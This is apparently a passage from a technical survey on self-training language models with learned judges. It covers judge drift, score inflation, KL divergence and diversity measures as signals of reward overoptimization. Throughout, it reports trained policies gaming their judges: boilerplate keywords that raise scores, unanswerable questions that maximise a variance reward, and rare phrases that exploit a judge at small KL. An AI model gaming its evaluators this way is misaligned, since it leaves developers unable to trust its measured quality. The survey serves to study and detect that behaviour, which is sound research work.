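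The reference can also be too easy or too coarse to show progress. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) therefore responds to a plateau with a finer diagnosis, then harder problems and finally related tasks. If the policy still shows no progress, the developer can return to the stalled checkpoint and run one round with known answers or new human preferences in place of the judge. An improvement on held-out problems would mean that the judge had been limiting the policy. If performance doesn't improve, the limit is more likely to be the prompts, the similarity of the sampled answers or the model's own ability.

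## How can drift in the judge be detected?

A judge can become less reliable during self-training in two ways. Its verdicts can change, because the developer retrains it or because it shares weights with the policy. The answers can also change, so that even a frozen judge sees more of the mistakes it tends to miss. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* gives an example of the second. A program that rewrote an agent's instructions found that the judge weighted certain keywords heavily, and made the agent begin every explanation with boilerplate containing them. This raised the scores, although the boilerplate added nothing to the explanations.

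### Four measurements

Researchers use at least four different measurements as evidence about a judge, and they often run them together.

| Measurement | What stays fixed | New labels each round? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people or known answers on the policy's current answers | Nothing | Yes |
| Agreement between successive versions of the judge | The answers | No |
| Agreement between two ways of getting a verdict from one model | The model and the answers | No |
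| Score on a fixed benchmark | The answers and their labels | No |

Only the first measures judge drift directly. The benchmark score is much cheaper, but it can rise while the first measurement falls.

Suppose a benchmark contains 50 correct answers, 40 muddled wrong ones and 10 tidy wrong ones, and the policy's answers start with the same mix. The judge is right about 90% of the correct answers, 70% of the muddled wrong ones and 30% of the tidy wrong ones. After retraining, the judge's rates are 90%, 90% and 20%. By then the policy writes more tidily, and out of 100 of its answers, 50 are correct, 10 are muddled and wrong, and 40 are tidy and wrong. The table shows how often each version of the judge is right.

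| | Benchmark answers | Policy's new answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 76% | 64% |
| Retrained judge | 83% | 62% |

The benchmark score has risen by 7 points, while the judge's accuracy on the policy's current answers has fallen from 76% to 62%. Most of that fall comes from the change in the answers, since the original judge's accuracy would have dropped to 64% on the same answers.

A developer has to keep old answers and old versions of the judge to fill in such a table. *DRACO* (2026), a method for training agents, shows how to compare judges on the same material. To test how well the policy could replace GPT-5.4 as the judge, the researchers saved the judge's prompts and sent each step's prompts, word for word, to the policy's checkpoint from the previous step. Training a second policy with the other judge would have mixed differences between the judges with differences between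 the policies. They note that the comparison measures agreement with GPT-5.4, not correctness.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports the first kind of measurement, using an answer key instead of people. The researchers labelled 25,600 answers that a 1.7-billion-parameter policy wrote during training. The judge, which had never seen the key, gave each answer a probability of being correct. Its average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps. The gap's steadiness matters more than its size, because a constant gap cannot make flat accuracy look like progress. But the run was short compared with the majority-vote experiments by Shafayat and colleagues, where accuracy on the hardest training set peaked only after 400 to 600 steps.

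### Higher scores for the same answers

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (July 2024) was an early attempt to train the judge along with the policy. One model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had three roles. As the policy, it wrote seven answers to each prompt. As the judge, it gave each answer eleven scores out of 5, and the averages determined which answers to prefer. As the "meta-judge", it compared pairs of judgments of the answer whose scores varied most, and chose the more accurate judgment in each pair. DPO then trained the model on both the preferred answers and the preferred judgments for two rounds, and on only the answers for the last two.

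The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Ordinary self-rewarding with similar length controls reached 35.5%, so training the judge seems to have helped.

The researchers also had successive versions of the judge score answers from the original model. The mean score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 after two rounds of judge training. The answers had not changed, so the whole increase came from the judge. The likely cause is that the meta-judge trained the judge to give higher scores. When two judgments gave different scores, the meta-judge chose the higher one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The researchers note that scores close to the maximum also made it harder to tell good answers from better ones.

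A developer can detect this kind of inflation without labels by having the judge rescore a fixed set of old answers every round. Suppose the average score of the policy's current answers rises from 4.1 to 4.8, while the score of the old answers rises from 4.1 to 4.7. Then only 0.1 of the 0.7-point increase reflects a difference between the new answers and the old ones, and even that 0.1 could come from exploiting the judge.

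The judge's agreement with people did not rise similarly. The table gives the average rank correlation between the judge's scores and human rankings of 580 answers to 190 prompts.

| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Rewarding | 0.321 | 0.210 | 0.382 | 0.329 | 0.326 |
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 0.321 | 0.298 | 0.347 | 0.251 | 0.283 |

With about three answers per prompt, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.1, so the improvement in round two may be partly chance. By round four, the correlation had returned to its starting level. The researchers suggest that the model's own answers had become too different from the human-ranked ones. If so, these figures may understate or overstate how well the judge did on the model's own answers. The human-ranked answers were the same in every round, so this is a fixed benchmark and doesn't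 measure the judge on the model's current answers.

The figures for ordinary self-rewarding also changed, although that method never trains the model specifically to judge. The same model serves as judge and policy, so training the policy also changes the judge. A developer who wants a frozen judge has to keep a separate copy of the model.

### Why consistency is not correctness

*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) used Kendall's tau to measure how similarly successive versions of a judge rank the same answers. Tau is the share of pairs that both versions put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Five answers form ten pairs, so if two versions agree on eight pairs and disagree on two, tau is 0.6. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones.

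Under ordinary self-rewarding with Llama 3, tau averaged −0.22 between the first two versions and −0.08 between the next two. Each new version therefore reversed the order of more than half the pairs of answers. The first two versions chose the same best and worst answers for only 3% of prompts, less than the 5% expected from random rankings. DPO trains on the best and worst answers, so the training pairs depended heavily on which version ranked the answers.

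Low consistency between the current and previous judges' rankings was a useful warning in experiments with CREAM, which makes training more cautious when those rankings disagree. If the two versions agree on 73% of pairs, the loss gives a weight of 0.73 to the current judge's preference and 0.27 to the opposite preference. Tau, which measures agreement between the rankings, rose to 0.46 and then 0.84. CREAM reached an average accuracy of 83.4% on five tests with known answers, compared with 80.7% for ordinary self-rewarding. With Llama 2, ordinary self-rewarding reduced average accuracy from 49.4% to 40.1%, while CREAM raised it slightly to 50.5%.

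High consistency between successive judges offers little reassurance. By the last round, CREAM's successive judges ordered 92% of pairs the same way but picked the better answer at most 70% of the time. A frozen judge always has a Kendall's tau of 1 with its earlier self, however bad it is. Tau also doesn't detect the score inflation seen in Meta-Rewarding, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the order unchanged.

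A similar problem arises when a developer compares two kinds of verdict from one model. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) prompted a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters for explicit verdicts and derived implicit verdicts from the model's own probabilities, using the same reward formula as DICE. The two kinds of verdict disagreed on about half of the pairs in all three rounds, the rate expected by chance. But if one kind of verdict is random, the two will disagree half the time however accurate the other is. On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, this model's explicit verdicts were only about 50% accurate.

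Agreement between the two kinds of verdict is useful evidence that they are right if they make different mistakes. Suppose each is 60% accurate and their errors are independent. They agree on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of pairs, and are right on 0.36/0.52 = 69% of those. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on every pair but are right on only 60%. On RewardBench, the verdicts they agreed on were more accurate than either kind alone. But under ordinary self-rewarding, the accuracy of these shared verdicts fell from round to round in the instruction-tuned version of the model.

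The paper's remedy is to train the two kinds of verdict to agree and to use only the pairs on which they do. This raised the base Mistral model's length-controlled win rate from 10.8% to 24.9%, while ordinary self-rewarding barely changed it. The shared verdicts also became more accurate on RewardBench. Accuracy on grade-school maths stayed between 36% and 37%, which the researchers attribute to gentle training on unrelated prompts. The RewardBench results are the more important check, because the two kinds of verdict can also come to agree by making the same errors. Zhou found shared errors even among judges from different model families.

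### A loop small enough to measure exactly

*A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, 2026) builds a toy loop that allows real quality and judge drift to be measured without sampling error. The policy writes sequences of four tokens from a vocabulary of eight, so there are only 8⁴ = 4,096 possible outputs. Each has a fixed true quality that is hidden from the judge. The policy and the judge are small neural networks, and the judge's initial judgments partly reflect true quality because of earlier training.

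Sarr went through every possible output at each iteration to calculate four quantities exactly: the policy's expected true quality, its entropy, the average score the judge gave it, and the judge's alignment. Alignment is the rank correlation between the judge's scores and true quality.

In the basic version, the judge was retrained on the policy's outputs after every policy update. True quality rose sharply in the first iteration and then barely improved. By the third iteration, the policy's entropy was close to zero, so it wrote nearly the same sequence every time. The judge's alignment fell, most steeply at the start, while its average score for the policy kept climbing. Sarr attributes this to the policy narrowing too quickly, which left the judge to learn from a shrinking range of outputs.

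Sarr then tried other ways of handling the judge.

| Treatment of the judge | Final true quality | Final alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained after every policy update | 1.59 | 0.45 |
| Frozen | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| Several judges, with averaged scores | 1.75 | 0.48 |
| Reset to its starting state at intervals | 1.77 | 0.72 |
| Retrained once every ten policy updates | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| Retrained every ten updates and corrected with some true labels | 1.98 | 0.72 |
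| Corrected continuously with true quality | 2.21 | 0.99 |

Freezing the judge preserved its alignment but hardly improved the final quality. Retraining it ten times less often improved quality much more, even though alignment ended slightly lower. Alignment can be a poor guide to final quality because it is measured over all 4,096 outputs, most of which the trained policy almost never produces. A judge can score well on it, as on a very broad benchmark, and still be wrong about the few outputs that matter at that stage of training.

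This is a toy experiment with no language, no prompts and only one type of network. Sarr averaged five runs and reported the best of three retraining intervals. One of the basic runs ended much worse than the others. Averaging several judges avoided that result without improving the best runs, and this alone raised mean quality by 0.15. About half of the slower judge's advantage of 0.32 could therefore come from avoiding one bad run.

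### Freezing, slowing down or recalibrating

A frozen judge keeps scores comparable across rounds, but it also keeps any weaknesses that the policy exploits. In twelve combinations of policy and frozen judge, Wang found that acceptance rose but held-out accuracy never improved by more than 4 percentage points. Judges that were better at separating correct answers from wrong ones tended to be fooled less, with a rank correlation of −0.69. A good frozen judge may therefore be adequate for a short run, as in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*.

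In longer loops, parts of the system other than the policy can also exploit the judge. In *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write questions, answer them using a search tool, and judge the answers. The question writer received a higher reward when the judge's scores for different answers to the same question varied more. This was meant to favour questions that the policy could answer only some of the time.

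When Sun and colleagues left out the judge's own training, the loop worked for two cycles. In the third, the question writer began to produce questions that were extremely hard or had no answer. The judge's scores for these were close to random. If it accepts four of eight answers by chance, the scores are as varied as they can be and the question writer gets the maximum reward. The policy learned little from such questions and its test accuracy stopped rising. (The paper calls this judge frozen, although the three roles share weights, so it may have changed somewhat.)

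Retraining the judge on the loop's latest questions and answers greatly reduced the exploitation, and accuracy rose for longer before it levelled off. In the third cycle, Sun and colleagues added real verification examples built from 1% of another project's training data, and accuracy rose further. They measured the policy on seven question-answering datasets with known answers, so its gains are fairly convincing. They tested the judge on correct answers from those datasets and wrong ones written by GPT-4o-mini, so its rising accuracy does not establish that it got better at spotting the policy's own mistakes.

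Retraining the judge is not enough by itself. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that the policy and an updated judge can settle into a new form of reward hacking. This risk depends largely on where the judge's new labels come from.

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) avoids using the judge's own scores as labels. It trains one model to write tasks and another to solve them, then retrains the judge on two kinds of answer pairs. In the first kind, the solver's answer counts as better than the task writer's attempt, and in the second, an answer assembled from solved subtasks counts as better than one written in a single attempt.

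Chu and colleagues checked these assumptions with Claude Opus 4.8. In the first round, its judgments matched 88% of the labels of the first kind but only 21% of the second. Training used both kinds equally, so by this measure about 55% of the labels were right, barely better than chance. The match rate for the second kind passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70% to 80%, while the rate for the first kind fell to about 66%.

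The judge's accuracy on RM-Bench, a fixed benchmark for reward models, rose from 92.6% to 94.0%. On the hard pairs, in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style, accuracy rose by 4.8 points. This is encouraging because a judge's preference for elaborate style is easy to exploit. But the judge was already a strong reward model before the loop began, so the experiment does not show that a loop can produce a good judge from scratch.

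A version with a frozen judge kept up for three rounds and then levelled off, finishing with an average score of 34.5, compared with 37.6 for the version without one. The difference was 4.4 points on open-ended tasks, which other language models graded, but only 1.7 points on benchmarks with checkable answers or instructions. With a smaller judge, the difference on the checkable benchmarks was 0.6 points. Chu and colleagues stopped each run when its benchmark average began to fall, so the final scores are probably a little optimistic.

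*Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriFine, a system that trains a driving policy to explain what it sees and predict a path for the car. A separate, fixed evaluator compares the policy's explanations with human-written ones. If the evaluator's score stops improving, or if changes in the judge's reward no longer match changes in that score, human experts help correct the judge on difficult cases from the latest policy.

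The original judge's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with human scores on held-out cases from the first round, but only 0.07 on the harder cases that came later. Recalibration raised the correlation on the harder cases to 0.74. A judge that passed its first test can therefore fail on later answers. The drop probably exaggerates the drift on typical answers, because the system searches for cases on which the judge is uncertain or inconsistent.

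Over three rounds, the policy's score from the fixed evaluator rose from 60.6 to 71.6 out of 100. That evaluator's scores had a correlation of 0.82 with human scores, so it is a reasonable reference for the explanations. The predicted paths hardly changed, and their average distance from the human driver's path went from 2.14 metres to 2.12.

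## What does growing KL divergence show?

A developer can track KL divergence, the policy's distance from a reference model, at every training step without the new labels needed to recalibrate a judge. Growing KL is a reason to check the judge again, because the policy now writes answers unlike those the judge's developers tested it on. But a policy also has to move away from the reference model to improve. In the majority-vote experiment by Shafayat and colleagues, KL jumped at about the time accuracy collapsed, while other policies have moved far and still improved.

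### Estimating KL from samples

Calculating KL exactly would require covering every answer the policy could write, so developers estimate it by averaging the log ratio of new to old probability over a sample of the policy's answers. This average approaches the true KL as the sample grows, but it is noisy when the sample is small. In the baker's example, where the policy moved from an even split between 22 and 32 to answering 32 nine times in ten, the true KL is 0.37 nats. Each sampled 32 contributes 0.59 to the average and each 22 contributes −1.61. With four samples, there is a 5% chance of drawing 22 at least twice, which makes the estimate negative even though the true KL can't be.

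Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, reduce the noise by using the models' probabilities for every possible next token, not just the one the policy sampled. They calculate the exact KL between the two next-token distributions at each position and sum the results over the answer. They prove that this estimate is unbiased and never noisier than the simple average.

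A common shortcut for estimating KL is to average half the squared log ratio. *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) describes this as a good but biased estimator. In the baker's example it gives 0.28 instead of 0.37. The error can be much larger when the models are far apart. If the log ratio were 20 for every answer, the true KL would be 20 nats and the shortcut would give 200.

Many training libraries use another estimator from Schulman, which is unbiased and never negative. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* calculates it for each token. According to the function's documentation, the estimate is unbiased only on tokens sampled from the policy itself, so answers saved from an earlier round give a biased estimate. It also matters whether a figure is per token or per answer, since 0.05 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 200-token answer.

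### The choice of reference model

KL from the previous round's policy can stay small while KL from the original model grows. Suppose each of ten rounds moves the policy 1 nat from the previous round's policy. Gao and colleagues assume that the square root of KL adds up across rounds, because in their experiments KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. On that assumption, the policy ends up 10² = 100 nats from the original model. The total would be smaller if the rounds pushed the policy in unrelated directions.

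Resetting the reference also weakens a KL penalty of weight β. Each full round multiplies each answer's probability by e^(reward/β) and then rescales, so if the judge stays the same, k full rounds with resets have the same effect as one round with a penalty of β/k. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) derive the same equivalence in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In their experiments, however, resetting the reference gave a higher true reward than lowering the penalty did. Their explanation is that resets steer training towards policies whose reward changes little when the policy changes slightly, and that the judge tends to be more accurate for such policies.

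*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, describes a failure it calls reference drift. The reward rises steadily, but KL from the frozen starting model keeps climbing and the held-out score falls, typically between steps 100 and 300. The collection recommends keeping the original reference and either using a stronger penalty or stopping earlier. A developer who prefers to reset the reference during training can still log KL from the original model separately.

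### The overoptimization curves

The idea of plotting real quality against KL comes largely from Gao and colleagues. With d for the square root of KL from the starting policy, they found that the gold reward follows

d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The starting policy's gold reward is set to zero. The constants α and β are fitted to each experiment, and this β is unrelated to the weight of a KL penalty. Roughly, α determines how fast quality rises at first, and β determines how soon the judge's errors offset that rise.

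For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, it peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, where the gold reward has risen by 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. Reaching 4 nats requires picking the best of about 147 answers per prompt. The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β = 4, or 16 nats, but getting there would take about 24 million answers per prompt. The number of answers needed therefore puts a practical limit on this kind of exploitation.

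For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gain is α − β ln d − β. The gain peaks where this slope is zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1), and returns to zero at d = e^(α/β). The KL divergence at that second point is about 7.4 times its value at the peak, compared with 4 times for best-of-n.

Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to results with up to 1,000 answers (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000 answers (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable at short distances because its slope is infinite at zero.

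### Why one threshold does not fit every method

The two formulas place the peak at very different distances, and the peak for reinforcement learning is far more sensitive to the constants.

| α/β | KL at the peak, best-of-n | KL at the peak, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 nat | 7.4 nats |
| 3 | 2.25 nats | 55 nats |
| 4 | 4 nats | 403 nats |

Each method has its own fitted constants, so the rows do not compare matched experiments. But Gao and colleagues also found directly that reinforcement learning reaches a far higher KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization. Best-of-n chooses among answers the starting model already gives, and its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the previous step's policy, and some of the policy's movement changes neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward.

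When the judge was a larger reward model, β was smaller, which moves the peak to a higher KL. Policy size mattered much less, as policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL. A KL limit measured on a small policy may therefore be useful for a larger one if the judge and training method are the same, though this evidence comes from only two policy sizes.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found similar curves for DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. Win rates generally rose and then fell as KL grew. The policies allowed to move furthest did best a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data, then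 got worse as KL kept rising. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the evidence that win rates rise and then fall is stronger than the evidence for the exact shape of the curve.

These methods have no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues point instead to a gap in the DPO loss, which depends only on the answers in the training pairs. Suppose one pair prefers 22 to 32 and another prefers 32 to 22, and the reference model finds both equally likely. The loss is lowest whenever the policy also gives them equal probability, whether that is 50% each or 5% each with the other 90% on an answer that appears in no pair.

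### How far the preference data can support

In their September 2026 revision of the scaling laws, Aouad and colleagues ask how far a policy should move given the amount of data behind its judge. They treat the true rewards of possible answers as draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a policy has moved K nats from the starting policy, its gain in true reward is at most

K/t + tσ²/2

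for every positive t. The bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). A policy that has moved 4 nats can therefore have gained at most 2.8 standard deviations, however good its judge is.

The data sets a second limit, because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and provide no information about the quality of any others. The possible gain therefore grows with √(ln M), and a policy that moves much further than about ln M nats has little more to gain and risks exploiting the judge. The exact limit also depends on how many of the compared answers are relevant to a given prompt. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, roughly doubles ln M and raises the possible gain by about 40%.

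Aouad and colleagues tested this range with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the reference. The predicted form fitted the peak rewards closely, though with the smallest judge a plain ln M fitted almost as well. They tested best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers, but not policies trained with reinforcement learning. The result is a good reason to let a policy move further when its judge has more data, but it does not give a threshold in nats for stopping a training run.

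### Four rounds with a retrained judge

Gao and colleagues also predicted what would happen if a developer retrained the judge between rounds. If k rounds each cover an equal part of the distance d, and the constants stay the same, the total gold reward is

k × (d/k) × (α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

The extra term β ln k moves the peak to k times the original d, or k² times the original KL. With four rounds, a policy could therefore reach 16 times the original KL before quality declined. They warned that this might hold only up to some number of rounds.

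Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of a human rater. In each round, this simulated rater compared pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. They trained a new 70-million-parameter judge on the comparisons, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. The KL penalty was very weak, so the policies could move far. For most setups, they repeated the whole process with eight random seeds.

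In the first round, the true reward collapsed at large KL divergences and turned negative beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies trained against the newer judges still had a positive true reward at the same divergence. The gap between the judge's scores and the true reward had also narrowed, although the gains became small after three rounds and some overoptimization remained. At the same KL divergence, a policy could therefore be useful or severely exploit its judge, depending on which judge it was trained against.

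Training the judge on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Training it on only the latest comparisons, or on a fixed-size sample from all rounds, also prevented the collapse but gave lower true rewards. Averaging the judges from different rounds was no better than using the latest one, at least with judges this small.

The starting point of each round mattered as well.

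| Starting point of each round | Result |
|---|---|
| Original model | Most reliable, with the least exploitation |
| Weights interpolated towards the latest policy | Steady improvement on average, but badly exploited runs did not recover |
| Latest policy | Exploited the judge again in round two; average true reward did not rise above zero in rounds three and four |

Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure in the last row to falling entropy. After so much training, the policy's answers varied little, so the better judge had few alternatives to reward. Restarting from the original model avoids this but discards whatever the policy had learned. Continuing from the latest policy is closest to what Gao and colleagues assumed, and it did worst, possibly because the first round had gone well past its peak. Wolf and colleagues therefore stress early stopping for anyone who does not restart.

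The figure of 200 nats may not be the true KL, because Wolf and colleagues do not state their estimator. They largely follow the setup of *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), which estimated KL as half the squared log ratio. If they used the same estimator on whole answers, a reading of 200 would mean a true KL of at most 20 nats. The comparison between rounds would still hold, but a developer with a different estimator could not use the 200-nat threshold.

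### Large KL without an exploited judge

Batjargal and Tomuro (October 2026) reported a case where KL grew for another reason in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter coding model on 311 short Python problems and rewarded it for passing executed tests. A second version also learned to choose the better of two programs and to repair failing ones, using the same small set of trainable weights. The held-out reference for both versions was the 164 HumanEval problems.

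| Measure | Start | Execution only, round 5 | With extra tasks, round 5 | With extra tasks, round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL from the starting model | 0 | 0.0024 | 0.0822 | 0.0957 |
| Pass rate in training | not reported | 67.2% | 65.7% | 69.6% |
| HumanEval accuracy | 79.6% | 79.6% | 77.1% | 77.4% |
| Tokens per training answer | not reported | about 180 | 95 | 86 |

At round five, the KL divergence of the version with extra tasks was 34 times that of the execution-only version, even though its KL penalty was stronger. If these figures are averages per token, as is usual with GRPO, the ratio per answer is closer to 18, because the version with extra tasks gave answers about half as long. Its training pass rate was slightly lower than the execution-only version's in round five. It reached its highest pass rate in round six, but a server failure had already stopped the execution-only run,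 so the two can't be compared for that round.

The evidence that the extra movement did harm is weak, because the difference on HumanEval is about four problems, each version ran with only one random seed, and the extra tasks also meant more training steps. Nothing in the study suggests that programs passed the tests without solving the tasks. The rising pass rate in training was probably real, and any loss on HumanEval would be due to failed transfer or interference from the extra tasks.

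In a shorter preliminary run, a version with extra tasks reached a KL of 0.094. Its accuracy on unseen problems from the training benchmark rose from 63.4% to 65.8%, while its HumanEval accuracy fell from 79.6% to 77.3%. Both changes are small, but they illustrate why we cannot tell from KL divergence alone whether a policy has improved.

### Exploitation at a small distance

A low KL does not rule out proxy exploitation. Gao and colleagues give the example of a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter judge, the judge's top choice among 10 answers was "A sponge". Its top choice among 30 was a sentence about stirring liquids, and among 100 it was a description of a tornado. The judge's score rose from 0.23 to 0.65 and then 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.15 and then −0.34. By the best-of-n formula, the KL from the initial policy was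 only 1.4, 2.4 and 3.6 nats. Results for single questions are erratic, though, and the gold score recovered at larger n.

A policy can exploit the judge with little KL divergence if the starting model already produces the exploit occasionally. Suppose one in 100 of the starting model's answers contains a phrase that always makes the judge overrate the answer. A policy that includes the phrase in every answer, and otherwise writes as before, has a KL divergence of ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats from the starting model. Reinforcement learning can produce far more divergence than that through changes that don't affect quality.

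Only a KL very close to zero offers much reassurance. By Pinsker's inequality, the share of answers that a fixed judge accepts can change by at most √(KL/2), with KL measured per answer. At 0.02 nats, the limit is 10 percentage points. At 0.37 nats, it is 43 points, and the policy in the baker's example nearly reaches it by going from 50% wrong answers to 90%. The same limit applies to real accuracy, so a policy with a very small KL cannot have improved much either.

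### What a KL penalty cannot prevent

KL measures distance but not direction, and a penalty on KL has the same weakness. *GARDO* (2025), a study of image-generating models, shows this with the formula for the optimal policy. The ratio between the probabilities of two outputs is

(their ratio under the reference model) × e^(difference in reward/β).

If two outputs are equally likely under the reference model, only the judge's scores separate them. In the baker's example, the judge gave the tidy wrong answer 0.9 and the tidy correct one 0.8. If both start out equally likely, a penalty with β = 0.1 leaves the wrong answer 2.7 times as likely as the correct one. Raising β to 1 reduces this to 1.1 times, but no penalty can make the correct answer more likely than the wrong one. A penalty helps when the correct answer is already more likely under the reference model, because it then preserves some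 of that advantage.

In experiments, KL penalties have mostly limited how far training goes. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty did not change the gold reward at a given KL, so it acted like early stopping. It also widened the gap between the proxy and gold rewards, though they caution that this could depend on their training settings. Coste and colleagues eliminated overoptimization with a penalty alone, but this required a weight of 0.2 and reduced performance considerably. When they used five reward models and either took the lowest score or penalised disagreement among them, a weight of 0.01 was enough and did not notably reduce performance.

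Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail completely if the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose a typical answer scores about 1, but one answer in a billion is worthless and scores 1,000. A policy that gives such an answer 1% of the time raises its average score by about 10 while diverging only 0.15 nats from the original policy, and its other answers are no better than before. With heavy tails, there is always a rarer answer whose score is high enough to yield an even larger gain per nat.

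Kwa and colleagues measured several reward models and found errors consistent with light tails, so heavy-tailed errors may not be a problem for current judges. A judge that scores only between 0 and 1 cannot make heavy-tailed errors. But Zhou's policy exploited a judge that only accepted or rejected answers, so light tails do not rule out ordinary exploitation.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose a different measure of distance, χ² divergence, which can block the rare exploits. It averages the squared ratio of new to old probabilities under the reference model and subtracts 1. The policy that gives the one-in-a-billion answer 1% of the time has a χ² divergence of about 100,000. In the baker's example, the change from 50% to 90% has a χ² divergence of 0.64, whether the policy moves towards 32 or towards 22.

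Ackermann and colleagues note that recent papers omit the KL penalty when fixed rules check the answers, since it slows training and may not improve the result. They add that omitting it is riskier when a model is the judge. They instead penalise large gradients, which indicate that small changes in the policy would change the reward sharply. This worked better than a KL penalty in their experiments, including one with a judge that had the true answers. Their theory doesn't show that penalising gradients would stop a policy from settling on answers that the judge consistently overrates.

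## Is shrinking output diversity a sign of exploitation?

Unlike KL divergence, which compares the policy with an earlier model, diversity measures compare the policy's answers with each other, so a developer can compute most of them from one batch of samples. A policy that exploits its judge tends to repeat whatever the judge overrates, which makes its answers more alike. Answers also become more alike when a policy learns to solve a problem that has only one right answer.

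### Five measures on one set of answers

Suppose a policy writes four short answers to the baker's problem before training and four after it. The correct answer is 22.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 minus 50 is 22 | 82 minus 50 is 32 |
| 2 | 72 minus 50 is 22 | Selling 50 rolls leaves 32 |
| 3 | 82 minus 50 is 32 | The baker still has 32 |
| 4 | 62 minus 50 is 12 | Take 50 from 82: 32 |

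To keep the arithmetic simple, each word or number counts as one token, and the policy can output only the four answers, each with equal probability.

Token entropy is the average uncertainty about the next token. Before training, the first token is 72 half the time, 82 a quarter of the time and 62 a quarter of the time, so its entropy is 1.04 nats. The first token determines the other four, so the average is 0.21 nats per token. After training, four first tokens are equally likely, and the average rises to 0.28 nats.

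The distinct n-gram score is the number of different n-token sequences divided by the total number. The four answers contain 16 pairs of neighbouring tokens, and the number of different pairs rises from 8 before training to 16 after it.

Embedding spread is 1 minus the average similarity between answers. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Word counts are a crude substitute for embeddings here, so the similarity of two five-word answers is the fraction of words they share.

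The last two measures ignore wording. They are the number of distinct final answers and the difference between pass@k and pass@1, which shows how much extra attempts help. For example, if two of four answers are correct, pass@1 is 0.50. Only one of the six possible pairs of answers contains no correct one, so pass@2 is 5/6, or 0.83, and the difference is 0.33.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
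| Token entropy (nats per token) | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Distinct two-token sequences | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Embedding spread | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Distinct final answers | 3 | 1 |
| Pass@2 minus pass@1 | 0.33 | 0 |

The wording has become more varied, but every answer now ends in 32. A real embedding model would place the paraphrases close together, so its spread would rise less. If the policy had settled on 22 instead, with 72 in place of 82, every number in the last column would be the same, so none of the five measures shows whether the policy has settled on the right answer.

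### How far the measures agree in practice

The measures often move together within a single training run. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) varied the pressure on entropy while training a 7-billion-parameter maths model, and found an average rank correlation of 0.88 between token entropy and n-gram diversity.

Comparisons between different models or tasks are less reliable. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026), the same increase in token entropy came with nearly three times the increase in semantic diversity after fine-tuning. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) found that the correlation between measures of wording and semantic entropy, which first groups answers by meaning, varied from task to task. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) notes that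 the share of distinct n-grams also depends on answer length. This matters in self-training because length often changes from round to round.

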